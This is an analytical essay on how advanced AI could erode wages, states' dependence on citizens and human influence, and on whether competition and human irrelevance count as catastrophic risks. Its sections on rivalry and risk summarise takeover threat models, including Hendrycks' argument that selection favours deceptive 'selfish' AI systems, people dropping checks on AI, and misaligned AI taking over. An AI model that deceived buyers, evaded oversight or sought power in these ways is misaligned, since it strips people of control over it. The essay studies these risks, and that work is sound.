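Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where audiences pay to see humans struggle. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" in which the human element is part of the product, partly because people want exclusive things.

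Even a mild taste for human services could in theory keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, illustrates this with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can give up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But there is a fixed supply of people, while machines multiply. If *L* stays at 1, consumers spend 9 percent of their money on human services when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10. They have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing.

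Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because the formula holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones instead. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. AI would be unusually good at inventing things.

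Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone who finds a robot taxi more pleasant may not take a human-driven one even if it is free. Other things besides people will also stay scarce, including beaches. Weapons will too, because their value depends on having more of them than a rival does. Trammell concludes that the taste for human services will probably slow the fall of the labour share but not reverse it.

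He acknowledges that his arguments vary in rigour, and nobody has evidence about people's tastes in a fully automated economy. Even if he is wrong, most of the money could go to a few star performers. People whose living depends on the rich enjoying their company are also in a weaker position than people who grow food.

### Bottlenecks, laws and taxes

Full automation could take a very long time. Jones and Tonetti find that automation speeds up growth only slowly, because tasks still done by people hold back the rest. Cost can delay it too. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that, for many tasks computer vision systems could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That study covered one kind of AI in 2024, and general-purpose agents may be cheaper to set up.

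A slow transition gives people time to adapt, but it may not protect their wages. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an economy in which the last human tasks disappear very gradually, yet growth becomes explosive and long-run wages stagnate.

Laws could reserve some work for people. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) counts legal rules and public trust among the temporary barriers to automation, and considers religion, sport, human connection and the oversight of AI more lasting ones. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic". They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

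Such laws are easiest to keep where foreign competition is weak. A country with human judges would lose little to one with automated courts, but a country that required human workers in its car factories would soon import its cars. Nostalgic jobs would therefore have to be mostly in local services, and a great many would be needed.

Governments could instead let machines do the work and share out the income. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), assesses public investment funds and taxes on robots and computing power. Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

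However, owners can invest in another country. If capital earns 5 percent a year and investors put all new money into a low-tax country, after around a decade that country will have twice as much capital as an equally rich high-tax one. If capital earns 100 percent a year, this takes a year or less. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. A country that kept its taxes low might outgrow all the others, and each government would have a reason to cut taxes before its neighbours did. Redistribution on the necessary scale would probably need an international agreement, which rivals in an AI race may find hard to reach.

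Redistribution can prevent poverty, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power that workers get from being able to strike.

### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors had replaced. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, and presumably had a comparative advantage in something, but farmers stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than their feed.

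The comparison with horses shows that being able to do useful work doesn't guarantee a living, but it is a poor forecast of what will happen to people. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, vote and change the law, and they begin the transition owning the whole economy. These differences protect people only as long as they last, and property already protects people unevenly because so many own very little.

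Korinek compares AI's possible effect on labour with that of industrialisation. In farming societies before industrialisation, land was scarce and population growth kept labour cheap. Industry made labour scarce and therefore well paid. AI could make labour abundant again, this time because machines can reproduce it. On this view, high wages for most people belong to a period of about two centuries and could end with it.

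### The labour market in late 2026

AI has not yet displaced enough workers to show up clearly in national statistics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, describes the effects so far as "relatively muted", even though AI use has grown rapidly. Evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI is mixed. HRD America reported in December that American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000.

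In February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its head, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. But according to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted only 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. The count could understate AI's effect because it omits people whom companies never hired, or overstate it because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

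ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market permanently, so labour's share of income should not fall. The figures to date fit that view, but Korinek and colleagues point out that they also fit the early part of a much larger change. They compare three scenarios to 2030, without assigning probabilities, and in all three almost all the divergence comes after 2027.

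In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without it, while owners of capital earn about 80 percent more. Wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs, such as construction.

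Even this scenario falls well short of making human work unnecessary, because displaced office workers can move to physical jobs that AI makes more valuable. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could eliminate those jobs. Falling pay in physical and office work at the same time would therefore be a more worrying sign than layoffs at software companies.

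## How states and armies could stop needing people

People who lose their wages would still have a vote, and their government could tax the owners of AI and share out the money. This remedy assumes that governments will keep serving people they don't need. The case for doubting that has four premises:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.
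2. AI can replace people in all three roles.
3. A state that keeps relying on people will fall behind rivals that don't.
4. People have less power over a government that can do without them.

The conclusion is that citizens lose their bargaining power, even if nobody intends it and every AI system does what its owner wants.

### What governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues make this argument as part of their thesis of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence in small steps as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. They point out that people influence a government deliberately, by voting or protesting, and also without trying, because the government can't function unless people work, pay taxes and mostly obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more. People overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state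 without it.

Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped fighting the crowds and joined them, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell. As Aschenbrenner argued, a ruler with robotic forces wouldn't face that danger. AI surveillance could also find the organisers before a protest began. AI officials would appeal to such a ruler too because, as long as they stayed under control, they would take no bribes and build no following of their own.

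*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on money. If educating a child costs a government 100 and the adult later pays 150 more in tax, the school pays for itself. If AI does the work the adult would have done, the government gets nothing back. It may still fund the school because voters insist, but it has lost a financial reason to do so. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals.

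They also suggest watching for the curse by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies as heavily as these two states depend on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

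### Conscription and the vote

The first premise is a claim about history, and researchers have tested parts of it. Ticchi and Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) theorizes that conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain, so an elite that depends on a mass army may promise them a share of the country's income or give them the vote.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, looked for this pattern in countries where some men could not yet vote. They found 47 occasions between 1834 and 1985 when a government extended the vote to more classes of men. They estimate that a country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of doing this in a given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 11.9 percent in wartime and 2.3 percent in peacetime, though the peacetime figure is not reliably different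 from 1.5 percent. Over a four-year war, these rates would give about a 40 percent chance of an extension with conscription and 6 percent without it.

This supports the premise only narrowly. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other steps towards democracy, such as making the government answer to an elected parliament. They also found that conscription did not make governments more likely to give women the vote. That fits the theory, since states rarely conscripted women, but it also means that half the population mostly won the vote for other reasons.

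The need for mass armies was temporary. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it would have had to live off the land it marched across. Railways let states put as much as a tenth of their population in uniform. From about 1970, missiles that could hit distant targets precisely made such armies less useful, and they shrank.

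Technology has already reduced the state's need for soldiers. Britain, France and the United States all gave up conscription, and none of them took the vote away from the men who no longer had to serve. Political rights can apparently outlast the need that helped to create them, which is evidence against the pessimists' view. But those governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so we can't infer from their experience what would happen if states stopped needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

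### What oil did to governments

Oil gives a government money without requiring much from its citizens, so oil-rich states are the closest test of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens' taxes. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy.

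Sceptics reply that dictatorship could lead to more oil production, if dictators pump more because they are desperate for money. Ross answers that bad government usually drives oil companies away. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as poorer countries do, so this bias should hide a resource curse rather than create the appearance of one. Scholars still disagree about what the curse is. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some describe it as longer dictatorship and others as greater stability for any kind of government.

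The evidence on how oil affects existing democracies is mixed. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, others don't, and a few find that the effect depends on how rich and well governed the country already is. If AI revenue worked like oil revenue, it would be more likely to keep dictators in power than to bring down established democracies.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 a person each year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. The figures for Oman contradict *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, which lists Oman among oil states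 where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. A ruler who fears a revolt may buy the population off with hospitals and schools. Drago and Laine doubt this would work under AI, because surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They also note that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later.

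Norway does not fit the comparison easily. It has put its oil money into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the happiest in the world. The Cato Institute's *Curse or Blessing?* (2017) also lists Australia, Canada and Chile as countries that have prospered while exporting minerals. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and that few countries are as well governed.

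Norway shows that a state with oil wealth need not neglect its people, but it is weaker evidence about a state that needs nobody. The Norwegian government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, relies on people to run its ministries, and conscripts young men and women. An army funded by oil still needs soldiers. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives governments a reason to invest in their people that AI would not.

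### How rivalry could spread the change

Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by MacInnes and colleagues, to argue that states can't freely choose their institutions, including whether to keep relying on people, because they have to compete with other states. When the best weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held most of the power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more equal. On this view, free and educated populations have lately made countries strong, but a new technology could end that.

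*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a more general argument from evolution. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, regardless of intent. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps. People will also remove their own safeguards. If a system runs for a year without needing correction, checking its work starts to look like a waste of money. *An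 Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that spreads because it helps people build smarter successors. Those successors are harder to understand, so people lose some control.

The three conditions are easy to meet, however. Web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example of evolution outside biology, have not taken power from anyone. The outcome depends on which traits spread, and people do much of the selecting. They could favour obedient systems, as farmers bred docile cattle. Hendrycks replies that buyers choose systems that *appear* useful, and a deceptive system can appear useful too. He also accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this kind of selection. His argument is therefore strongest where buyers can't check what they are getting and no law binds all the competitors, and both are often true of armies.

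Rivalry would probably push states harder to replace people in some areas than in others. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong pressure in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy. The pressure would be weaker in the courts and other local services, where keeping people puts a country at little disadvantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still prevent conquest, nuclear powers could also safely fall further behind than other countries could.

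### Commanders with authority on paper

Military competition could remove people from decisions even if the law requires them to take part. Suppose an air-defence system identifies 600 possible targets an hour and an officer must approve each one. A single officer would have six seconds per target, which is enough to press a button but not to investigate. Twenty officers would have two minutes each. If the enemy's system fires without human approval, even two minutes may be too long, and the army would have to choose between reacting late and treating approval as a formality.

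Something like this has already happened with much simpler machines. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew believed it. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and no good way to tell that the computer was wrong.

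Senior commanders usually have more time, but they could lose influence for a different reason. If an AI were right in 19 of every 20 disagreements with a general, a general who wanted to win would almost always follow its advice. The staff who could have checked that advice would get less practice, and the army would have less reason to train new ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process in civilian institutions. Officials treat human judgment as a harmful delay and delegate more, people lose their skills, and eventually nobody can contest the system's decisions. The general could still switch the AI off, but the army would then have to fight without it against an enemy still using its own.

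Commanders can delegate decisions to AI without losing control. They have always relied on reports they couldn't verify, and they can set limits in advance and review the results afterwards. Shooting down a missile requires a decision within seconds, but people usually have time to decide whether to start a war. Limits work only if someone can tell whether the system obeys them, however, and in a war between near equals each side will suspect that its own limits are helping the enemy.

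Automated forces would also remove soldiers who can refuse orders, whom Gubrud saw as a restraint on the state. That restraint is less reliable than people often assume. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no safer from coups, and conscripts took part in the 1973 coup that overthrew Chile's elected government. But a coup leader today has to persuade thousands of people to go along. With an automated army, a small group that controlled the command system might be able to carry out a coup alone.

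### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy democracy makes up for what people lose in the economy, it can make the political problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. The government could then threaten to cut off the payments.

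Companies can also use their wealth to change the law, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and AI companies would have far more to spend. AI could also change culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could remove that limit by writing, recommending and repeating ideas with little human involvement. A government could step in to protect the public, but doing so would give it more control over what its critics can say.

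This could begin before AI works independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their human members defer to the AI so much that the results no longer reflect their own values, important work will drift away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction if AI systems outbid people for land and energy. This is the least certain part of their thesis, because whoever controlled the resources could still choose to provide for people.

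### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that speed up disempowerment and hardly any that would slow it down. People have fought back before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers struck partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

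He also expects AI to spread at different speeds and have different effects across countries and regions, because the European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies. He thinks the greatest upheaval might come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before it arrives.

Jedlička is right that a smooth, worldwide slide into irrelevance is only one possibility, and the claim that it would be "global and permanent" needs more support than Kulveit and colleagues give it. But resistance can fail, as the Luddites' did against the looms. The Swing Riots may have achieved more, since there is some evidence that they helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. The rioters' government, however, depended on human soldiers and needed farm workers for the next harvest. People who revolt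 after their government has automated soldiering and farm work would have much less to bargain with. Early unrest could even persuade a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

### Delegates, laws and property

AI could also strengthen citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with opposing AI systems. A delegate could read every bill before parliament, explain how it would affect its user, and find other people who wanted the same changes.

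AI delegates would make people better informed and better organised, but they wouldn't make a government listen. A good lawyer helps a client because the court is obliged to hear the case. Delegates would therefore be most useful while citizens still had votes that counted. They would also have to be loyal to their users instead of the companies that built them. Even then, a ministry could use far more computing power than any citizen.

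Voters could use the power they still have to pass laws in advance. They could put a share of AI profits into a public fund, as Norway did with oil, or forbid the police to use automated weapons against crowds. *Position* argues for taxing AI now, while governments still have a reason to care about the people who would benefit. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. The research on oil gives this approach some support, since well-governed democracies have coped best with sudden wealth.

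However, voters would have to act on a danger most of them can't yet feel. Kulveit and colleagues also expect such laws to be stopgaps. The more wealth a restriction prevents people from creating, the more they gain by evading it. And as with high taxes on capital, a country that acts alone may fall behind others.

Property rights might protect people for longer. A government that confiscated pensions and houses would alarm the investors it relied on, and courts often go on enforcing old rules after the balance of power has changed. But property rights protect wealth better than influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. This happened without anyone having to seize the aristocrats' estates, because the entrepreneurs grew richer much faster.

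### Who would be left in charge

If the argument is right, countries that fall behind would lose influence first. They might have to buy AI from the leading country to run their ministries and defend their networks, and that country could then cut them off. Their voters could still choose their government, but that government would decide less. Citizens of the leading country would lose influence next, as their own government came to need them less.

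A state's officials and the owners of its AI companies would be the last to lose power. Aguirre thinks even they would lose it, because AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". They would depend on systems that planned strategy, drafted laws and ran companies faster than any person could follow. But dependence alone doesn't make someone irrelevant. An airline passenger can't fly the plane but still chooses where to go. If the systems faithfully pursued their owners' goals, the owners would remain powerful without understanding the details.

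Continued rivalry could take even that choice away. Suppose two equally strong powers each run on AI. One reinvests everything and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other spends part of its output on its people and grows by 20 percent. After ten years the first is more than twice as large. If the second feared being dominated, its leaders would have to copy the first, and neither side could pursue any goal except keeping up. Everyone, including the winners, would then be irrelevant, even though the AI still took orders. This would happen only if the contest lasted a long time, the two powers reached no agreement, and the smaller one had no secure defence, such as nuclear weapons.

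Power might instead pass to a few people. Drago and Laine expect the most powerful actors to remain under human control, at least for a while, and worry mainly about what those people would do with everyone else. In that case, a small group would win rather than everyone losing. This outcome might also be easier to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Human rulers quarrel, grow old and die, which has often given their subjects a chance to regain influence, although an automated army would make that chance harder to use.

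The remedies for the two dangers partly conflict. Better alignment makes AI systems less likely to escape their owners' control, but it also gives those owners more obedient soldiers and police. Forethought proposes spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, so that no single group can control all the advanced AI. That would make a dictatorship harder to establish. But it would also leave several powers competing, and they would still be under pressure to hand decisions over to AI unless they agreed on which decisions to keep for people.

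## Whether competition is a risk of its own

Competition might be a catastrophic risk in itself if rivals push one another into handing decisions to AI, or it might only make other dangers more likely. Engineers could make racing harmless by solving the alignment problem if it matters only because it leads to badly controlled AI, but not if it is dangerous even when every system works as intended.

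### Risk factors and structural risks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks of at least 100 million deaths, or of something morally about as bad. A race doesn't meet this definition by itself, because two companies could race to build AGI and, with luck, hurt nobody.

Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, fits better. A risk factor raises the probability of catastrophes without being one itself. To measure it, Ord asks how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity or its long-term potential, at one in six over the next century. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. He thinks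 the risk from asteroids is far below 1 percent, so on his figures easing tension between Washington and Beijing could matter more than tracking them. Gan similarly compares racing with a common pace in a model of three AI companies, but the numbers in it are assumed.

The contributions of different factors can add up to more than the whole risk. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 10 percent, but would be 4 percent without a race and zero if engineers solved alignment. Ending the race would then cut the risk by 6 percentage points and solving alignment would cut it by 10, which adds up to 16 points, more than the total risk. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the danger is due to competition.

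Ord also describes the opposite of a risk factor, a security factor, which lowers the total risk. He warns that both ideas can lead people to spread their efforts too thinly, because almost everything they care about affects the risk somehow.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that most accounts of harm from AI, which focus on misuse or malfunction, cover only the last step in a longer chain of causes. A technology can also create dangerous incentives for people who are neither malicious nor incompetent. One theory about the First World War is that railway timetables pushed governments towards rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still debate this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as planned.

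They compare such structural causes to the steepness of a slope before an avalanche. If the slope is steep enough, stopping one skier makes little difference, because somebody else will set off the snow. A danger is structural in this sense if changing the behavior of any one person or company would leave it about the same.

Their clearest example of competitive pressure is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

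Competition is a structural cause of risk, but this doesn't make it a separate kind of danger. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. But it singles out one kind of scenario that requires neither malice nor incompetence, in which people hand over control to AI because they can't stay competitive otherwise.

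A structural explanation also doesn't excuse anyone. Commenters on that post objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, and suggested using the law's finer distinctions between intent, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. By those distinctions, a company is reckless if it knows its haste could kill people and carries on because its rivals would.

Lists of AI dangers classify racing differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts AI races as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AI. But it calls the race an "environmental" cause, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by structure. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counts effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. It discusses loss of control separately and finds that experts disagree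 widely about its likelihood, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The effects on jobs and autonomy resemble human irrelevance, but they are outcomes that a race could bring about, as are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five risks and the three dangers in Rendall and colleagues.

### Two tests

Two tests help show what competition adds to each danger. In the no-race test, the technology still arrives, but nobody hurries to beat anyone else. In the alignment test, the race continues, but every AI system does what its owner intends. The table shows the results of both tests for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five risks and for the danger of being overtaken, which Rendall and colleagues add.

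| Danger | No race | Race with aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | Less likely | Gone, if all systems stay aligned |
| Somebody uses aligned AI to dominate others | Still possible | Still possible, perhaps more likely |
| A state starts a preventive war | Less likely | Still possible |
| Repeated disruptions cause society to collapse | Less likely | Still possible |
| People gradually become irrelevant | Slower, but still possible | Still possible |
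| A rival overtakes and dominates | Less likely | Still possible |

A developer with no rivals could still lose control of its AI through impatience or an honest mistake. Several patient developers could be more dangerous than one, even if none of them cared about winning. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging an unsafe design safe, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of ten builds it is 40 percent. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could have afforded to train a leading model. Persuading developers to slow down is therefore a different remedy from reducing their number.

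Solving alignment removes only the first of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five risks. If the five were independent and each had a 3 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent, and removing the first would lower it only to 11 percent. They add that the risks may not be independent, because evidence that AI is easy to control could make deliberate misuse more likely.

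The alignment test also favours the case for racing by assuming that every developer uses the solution. A developer in a hurry might skip a method that makes its system slower or more expensive. Rendall and colleagues add that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

Of the dangers, misuse by the winner depends least on the race. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A company or government that had never had a rival would be just as able to carry one out. Racing adds to the danger mainly by requiring speed and secrecy, which keep the public out of the decisions. Katzke and Futerman suggest that such an AI should follow moral or constitutional principles even against its operators'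 orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This goes beyond alignment in the usual sense, because an AI that did whatever its operators wanted would help them carry out the coup.

Preventive war requires at least two states, but they don't have to be racing, since a sudden lead can frighten rivals however it came about. Aligned AI might even increase the fear of domination, because a rival would know that the leader could use what it had built.

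Accumulative risk, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it, depends more on speed than on rivalry. Rapid advances would cause one disruption after another, each leaving society less able to cope with the next, until it collapsed beyond recovery. A developer with no rivals could also cause this if it moved fast enough. Ord gives mass unemployment from AI as an example of a risk factor. He told Fitch in an interview about *The Precipice* that countries struggling to support people without wages might turn to extreme policies and be less able to deal with other threats. People's loss of economic importance could therefore lead to a catastrophe long before they lost all influence.

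For irrelevance, the result of the no-race test depends on which competition ends. Ending the race between AI developers would only delay irrelevance, since the firms and armies that use AI would still compete. The timing matters less than it seems, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that any of their risks could materialise long after the first AGI. A careful, cooperative path to AGI could be followed by decades of fierce competition among those who use it.

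### Whether irrelevance is a separate danger

The best reason to treat human irrelevance as a separate danger is that it can happen without misaligned AI or anyone using AI maliciously. Efforts to align AI and keep it away from dictators could both succeed and still not prevent it.

But humans could become irrelevant even without competition. A single company that owned all advanced AI could stop employing people, and a world government with robot police could stop listening to them. People might also hand over decisions for convenience, as drivers do when they follow a navigation system.

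A monopoly's owner could stop the process by deciding to keep people involved, even if it was unlikely to, but an owner with competitors might lose its market or its security to rivals who didn't do the same. Under competition, irrelevance is therefore structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard, because changing one actor's behaviour would change little. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

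A monopolist who stopped needing other people would still be in charge, unless it gave up control through laziness or error, whereas a long contest could make even the winners irrelevant. This is the only danger for which competition is more than a risk factor. Competition also raises the other risks, probably by a lot in the case of loss of control.

### Whether irrelevance would be a catastrophe

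Whether human irrelevance would be a catastrophe if it killed no one depends partly on the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value or as a loss of potential. Under the first definition, people who are comfortable but powerless have suffered a catastrophe only if their future is likely to be much worse than it would otherwise have been. Under the second, they may have suffered one anyway, because they can no longer bring about better futures that used to be possible.

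An heir who never works may live very well, even though the economy doesn't need her. She keeps control over her own life because she owns her money, courts protect it, and she can dismiss the people who manage it.

Some philosophers think most people could enjoy a life like this. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for many people and that they should welcome its end. He thinks they could pursue skill and achievement in games and virtual worlds instead. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which human effort is no longer needed for anything practical. He thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they value for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that they must reach by their own efforts, such as climbing a mountain without a robot's help.

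These are good answers to the fear that life without work would be empty, but not to the fear of powerlessness. Bostrom assumes that the world has already dealt with problems of safety and government. Danaher also worries that automation could leave people passive, receiving benefits without shaping their own lives.

People could have good homes, medicine and entertainment but never be able to overrule the AI systems or owners that provide them. At any moment they may be as happy as the heir. But if there is a 5 percent chance each century that those in charge will stop treating them well, the chance that good treatment lasts 1,000 years is about 60 percent, and the chance that it lasts 5,000 years is about 8 percent. Because they could not replace their rulers, they could not recover from a bad century, as people with that power might.

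Human self-government carries risks too, and a well-designed AI might govern more reliably than people have. The philosopher Morgan Luck, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, wrote a 2025 paper on why domination by a friendly superhuman AI "might not be so bad". That may be true if the AI is friendly and stays that way. But people would have to judge this before giving up control, and they would have no remedy if they were wrong.

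A protected species is in a similar position. Ord told Fitch that people control their destiny as no other species does, while chimpanzees are "fundamentally at the mercy of humans". The number of mountain gorillas has grown since the 1980s, largely because people protect them. The gorillas had no part in that decision, and couldn't resist if people wanted their forest for something else. Ord worries that advanced AI could put humanity in this position. He also thinks a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime keeps people alive but permanently enslaved, would destroy humanity's potential.

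In a 2025 paper on AI takeover, the philosopher Adam Bales treats the meaning of disempowerment as a question to settle before estimating its likelihood. The example of an heir suggests that someone nobody needs can still have a good and secure life. The example of gorillas, which can't object to what humans do, suggests that even a good life isn't secure without that ability. A country with 90 percent unemployment, fair elections and a government that can overrule its AI would be in less danger than one with full employment and a government that can't.

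In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an even worse possibility, a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody there to benefit, which he called "a Disneyland without children". In this scenario, people are gone and the machines that replaced them feel nothing. If the machines had good experiences, someone who cared only about total happiness might see no loss, though others would still regret the end of humanity. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so people could not be sure which of these futures they were creating.

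Irrelevance is therefore a catastrophe if people can't reverse it, even if they are comfortable at first. By this standard, mass unemployment alone would not be a catastrophe, though it could cause great suffering. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention William MacAskill's word "mistopia" for a milder outcome, a future that is permanently worse than it could have been because careless development fixed the wrong values in place. People living in such a future might never know that a better one had been possible.

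### What ending competition could cost

One way to end the race would be to put all advanced AI under a single company, government or world authority. Some writers propose an international monopoly like the one the Acheson-Lilienthal report planned for atomic energy, according to Rendall and colleagues, who expect it to face some of the same obstacles.

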